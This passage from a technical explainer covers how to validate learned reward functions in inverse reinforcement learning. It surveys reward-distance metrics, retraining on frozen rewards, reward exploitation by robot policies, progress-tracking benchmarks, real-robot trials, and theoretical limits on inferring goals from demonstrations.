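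*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) illustrate the problem with a grid of 100 squares. The grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They propose a distance that works better on such sparse samples.

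With human demonstrators, there is usually no true reward to compare the inferred one against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards inferred by different methods or from different datasets instead, since a reward that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. But if all the methods used the same recordings, they may all make the same mistake.

### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

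The next test is to freeze the reward, train a randomly initialised policy on it, and measure how well that policy does the task. A reward that worked for the policy it was trained with can fail this test.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied this failure with rewards learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A labeller repeatedly picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour, and a network fits a reward to the choices. A policy called the sampler trains on that reward and produces the next stretches for the labeller to compare. The labeller was a program that knew the true reward, so McKinney and colleagues could calculate every policy's true score.

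In tests on the simulated Half Cheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied only how long the sampler trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps. Each run used 2,000 comparisons. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. Longer training produced a better sampler but worse new policies. With 8 million steps, nearly all the compared stretches showed good running, while with 1 million they covered good and bad running more evenly. They suspect that the reward from the longer training fitted good running too closely and gave new policies little guidance early in training.

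Anyone who judged these rewards by the sampler's score would have picked the worst ones. IRL can have the same problem, because expert demonstrations also consist mostly of good behaviour. Sapora and colleagues found that rewards from adversarial imitation failed to train new policies.

In a second experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms joined by a doorway. The sampler seldom left the right room, so the data hardly constrained the reward in the other. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both cases.

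Retraining tests and distance tests can give conflicting results. In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew once the sampler had trained for more than 400,000 steps, but new policies trained on the learned reward performed no worse.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes correcting flawed rewards with feedback and then training new policies on them. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, the new policies came close to the best possible performance. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as those policies. An engineer could also deliberately train for several times longer to test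 whether the reward still leads to good performance.

If a retraining run fails, the learning algorithm may be at fault rather than the reward. Training the same algorithm on a simple hand-written reward for the same robot is a useful check. A run can also succeed with a wrong reward. Suppose a person prefers a cup on the shelf to one on the table, and one on the table to one on the floor. If the fitted reward ranks the shelf first but the floor above the table, a new policy will still put the cup on the shelf, but a second robot that can't reach the shelf will put it on the floor. Gleave and colleagues make this point with three abstract states, and it is a good reason to repeat the retraining in a simulation of the target robot.

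### When the optimiser leaves the recordings

A reward network's outputs are close to arbitrary for states outside its training data. An optimiser maximises the predicted reward, so it tends to find states where the error is large and positive. This is called *reward exploitation*, or reward hacking.

Suppose the goal, which is the best state in the recordings, has a true reward of 1, and the robot can also reach 1,000 unrecorded states with a true reward of 0. If the fitted reward has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in those states, the largest error will typically be about 1.6, so the robot will choose an unrecorded state over the goal. Averaging five networks with independent errors lowers the largest error to about 0.7, and the robot chooses the goal again. Networks trained on the same data share some of their errors, so the real benefit is smaller, but the same effect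 explains the result with the two rooms.

A stronger learner can make the effects of a flawed reward worse. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Pan and others in which larger policies sometimes scored higher on a flawed hand-written reward but lower on the true one. A reward that passed its tests with a small policy should be tested again with a larger one.

Exploitation is visible in the training logs if they contain a measure of success that doesn't depend on the learned reward. For the pole, this could be how long it stays up.

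| Learned reward | Task success | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Training is working |
| Rises | Rises, then falls | The policy has found states that the reward overrates |
| Rises | Stays near zero | The reward misses the goal, or pays for merely continuing |
| Stays low | Stays near zero | The learner can't optimise the reward, or the reward is nearly flat |

If a progress model both supplies the reward and decides whether an attempt succeeded, the reward and the measured success rate can rise together while the robot does nothing useful. Someone then has to watch a sample of attempts, starting with those that scored highest. Logging the distance from each visited state to the nearest recorded one also helps. If this distance grows just as the learned reward diverges from task success, the policy has probably left the region where the reward is reliable.

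The simplest precaution is to save the policy regularly and keep the version with the highest task success rather than the highest learned reward. Averaging several reward networks takes little compute, and lowering the reward where they disagree steers the policy away from those states. Neither precaution fills the gap in the data. That requires refitting the reward or making new recordings that include clumsy starts and near failures.

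### Scoring mistakes and recoveries

Next, the engineer collects the retrained policies' attempts that fail, stall, undo earlier work, or go wrong and recover, and checks whether the frozen reward scores them sensibly. Zhang and colleagues point out that smooth successes can't show whether a model measures progress or just elapsed time.

Playing a successful attempt backwards is an easy way to test a progress score or a reward on transitions, but it doesn't suit every reward. If the reward depends only on the pole's angle, a swing-up and its reversal get the same undiscounted total because both pass through the same angles. With discounting, the reversal scores higher because it starts upright. Neither result means the reward is faulty.

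Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, also warn that reversed footage can be physically implausible and may not resemble a real mistake. Their benchmark, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 recordings (about 15.7 hours) of an AgiBot G02 robot doing two tasks. In one, it moves and turns parcels. In the other, it picks up medicine bottles, scans them and puts them in a basket. The annotations mark the stages of each task and every frame in which something is going wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Mistakes occur in 263 recordings, all but 18 of them from the bottle task.

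The reference progress rises during normal work and falls during an error. Many earlier tests compare a model's scores with the order of the frames, which penalises a model whose scores correctly fall during a setback. Suppose true progress over five frames is 20, 40, 60, 30 and 50%. A model that outputs exactly these values has a rank correlation with time of 0.5, while a model whose values keep rising gets a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the rank correlation between the model's scores and the reference progress.

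They tested their own model, REMORA, against an earlier one, SARM, training both on the same reference values. REMORA keeps a memory of earlier frames and assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. When the probabilities have several peaks, it picks the one nearest its previous estimate.

| Task and model | Average error, percentage points | Rank correlation with reference |
|---|---:|---:|
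| Parcels, REMORA | 1.10 | 0.999 |
| Parcels, SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 |
| Bottles, REMORA | 3.31 | 0.959 |
| Bottles, REMORA using the median instead of a peak | 6.04 | 0.870 |
| Bottles, SARM | 3.47 | 0.978 |

The parcel results show almost nothing about how REMORA handles mistakes, because only one of the 196 test recordings contains any. In the bottle test, 25 of the 120 recordings contain mistakes. On that test, REMORA's error is only about 5% lower than SARM's, and its ordering is worse. However, REMORA's estimates are much smoother, which matters if a robot is to learn from changes in the score.

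Even the bottle figures are averages over all frames, and errors take up only about 3% of the annotated bottle footage. A model could therefore miss most setbacks and still get a low average error. A separate score for the error intervals would be more informative. The size of each setback is also limited by a convention that progress falls no faster than it was rising before the error. A two-second fumble can erase at most two seconds' worth of earlier progress, whatever happened to the bottle.

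Every recording in ReSTEP ends in success, so the benchmark covers recovery but not final failure. Wang and colleagues tested only models trained for these two tasks, so the results don't show how a general progress model would handle mistakes. They also don't show whether better tracking would produce a better controller, because no robot has yet learned from REMORA's scores.

### A limited trial on the second robot

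Only a trial on the target robot can reveal simulator errors, motor delays and sensor faults. The engineer should set the starting positions, number of attempts and definition of success in advance, and include starting positions that aren't in the recordings. The first attempts should run at low speed with firm limits on force and workspace. A simple controller that tracks the recorded states is a good comparison, because if it performs as well, the inferred reward has added little.

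Logging the learned reward during the trial helps find the cause of a failure. If both the reward and task success are lower than in simulation, the problem is probably in the simulator or the policy. If success drops but the reward stays high, the reward itself may be wrong.

A short trial can reveal that a controller is bad, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to establish that one is good. After 20 successes in 20 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

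### Telling goals from mistakes

A robot can pass all these tests and still reproduce a demonstrator's mistake as if it were a goal. Suppose the demonstrators react to the tilting pole a fifth of a second late. A fitting program that models their reactions as instant may infer a reward that doesn't penalize tilt.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and accounts for all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any reward, some planner would turn it into the observed policy.

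The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person is rewarded for doing exactly what they did, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
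- The person is penalised for doing exactly what they did, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any correct explanation must contain. A sensible explanation must also specify when and how the person errs, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is longer, but don't prove it. They do prove that reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost no complexity. The people with the pole may have been trying to keep it up with some skill, or trying to drop it and failing just as consistently. Both accounts predict the same pushes and are about equally simple. Recording the same people under other dynamics helps with shaping, but doesn't help tell these two accounts apart.

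This is a strong argument against inferring goals with no assumptions, but robot engineers usually have some. Armstrong and Mindermann say that modest assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour could be enough to infer goals. They note that people often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so people must share such assumptions. In the pole experiment, the experimenters can rule out the reversed reward because they set the task.

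Entropy regularisation is also an assumption of this kind. It fixes the planner by assuming that better actions are more likely, which excludes the first and third pairs. A reward for doing whatever the person did still fits if rewards may depend on actions, which is another reason to define rewards on states.

Other evidence can improve the model of the demonstrator. An engineer can measure a person's reaction time on a task with a known goal, or ask the person whether a detour was deliberate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts to build known human biases into such models, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. In one of these, Chan and others found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the reward, which shrink as the model improves. Shah and others tried to learn the model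 from data in a separate step and ran into serious practical difficulties.

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong the model can be before it leads to the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this for three common models, assuming unlimited data, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

| Assumed demonstrator | What the model tolerates |
|---|---|
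| Always acts optimally | No error |
| Chooses actions with probability $\propto e^{\beta Q^*(x,u)}$, where $Q^*$ is the value of an action followed by optimal behaviour | Any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often, if only the best policies have to come out right |
| Maximises reward plus an entropy bonus | A wrong weight on the bonus, if the ranking of all policies has to come out right |

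The second model also gets the full ranking right if only $\beta$ is wrong, so it is not very important to know exactly how random a person's choices are.

Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an arbitrarily small error in either can put the inferred reward at a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true one, meaning the two are nearly unrelated. A tiny error in the estimated policy can even produce a reward almost opposite to the true one.

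These worst cases arise when the true reward may contain shaping that is very large compared with the real preferences. For example, suppose the potential of L exceeds that of G by 1,000. Shaping with a discount factor of 0.9 doesn't change the best policy, but a program that uses 0.91 will wrongly count a hundredth of the potential as a real preference. The resulting error is 10 per step, ten times the true difference between G and L.

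With a reward on states alone, the two-state example is much less sensitive to a small error in the assumed value. If the program assumes 0.89 instead of 0.9, the inferred difference between G and L is wrong by only about 1%. Skalse and Abate mention that restricting the possible rewards can soften their results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction. The true reward of a person who avoids effort may not satisfy it.

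Even with this restriction, long tasks remain sensitive to the assumed discount factor. In the density-ratio method, assuming a discount factor of 0.98 when the true one is 0.99 adds about 1% of the value function to the reward. Values can vary up to about a hundred times as much as the reward, so the added part can be as large as the reward.

An engineer can check for this by refitting the reward with several plausible discount factors, reaction delays and dynamics models, then training a new policy on each resulting reward. If the policies behave differently on the target robot, the recordings don't contain enough information to choose between the rewards, and asking the demonstrator may be the quickest way to decide.
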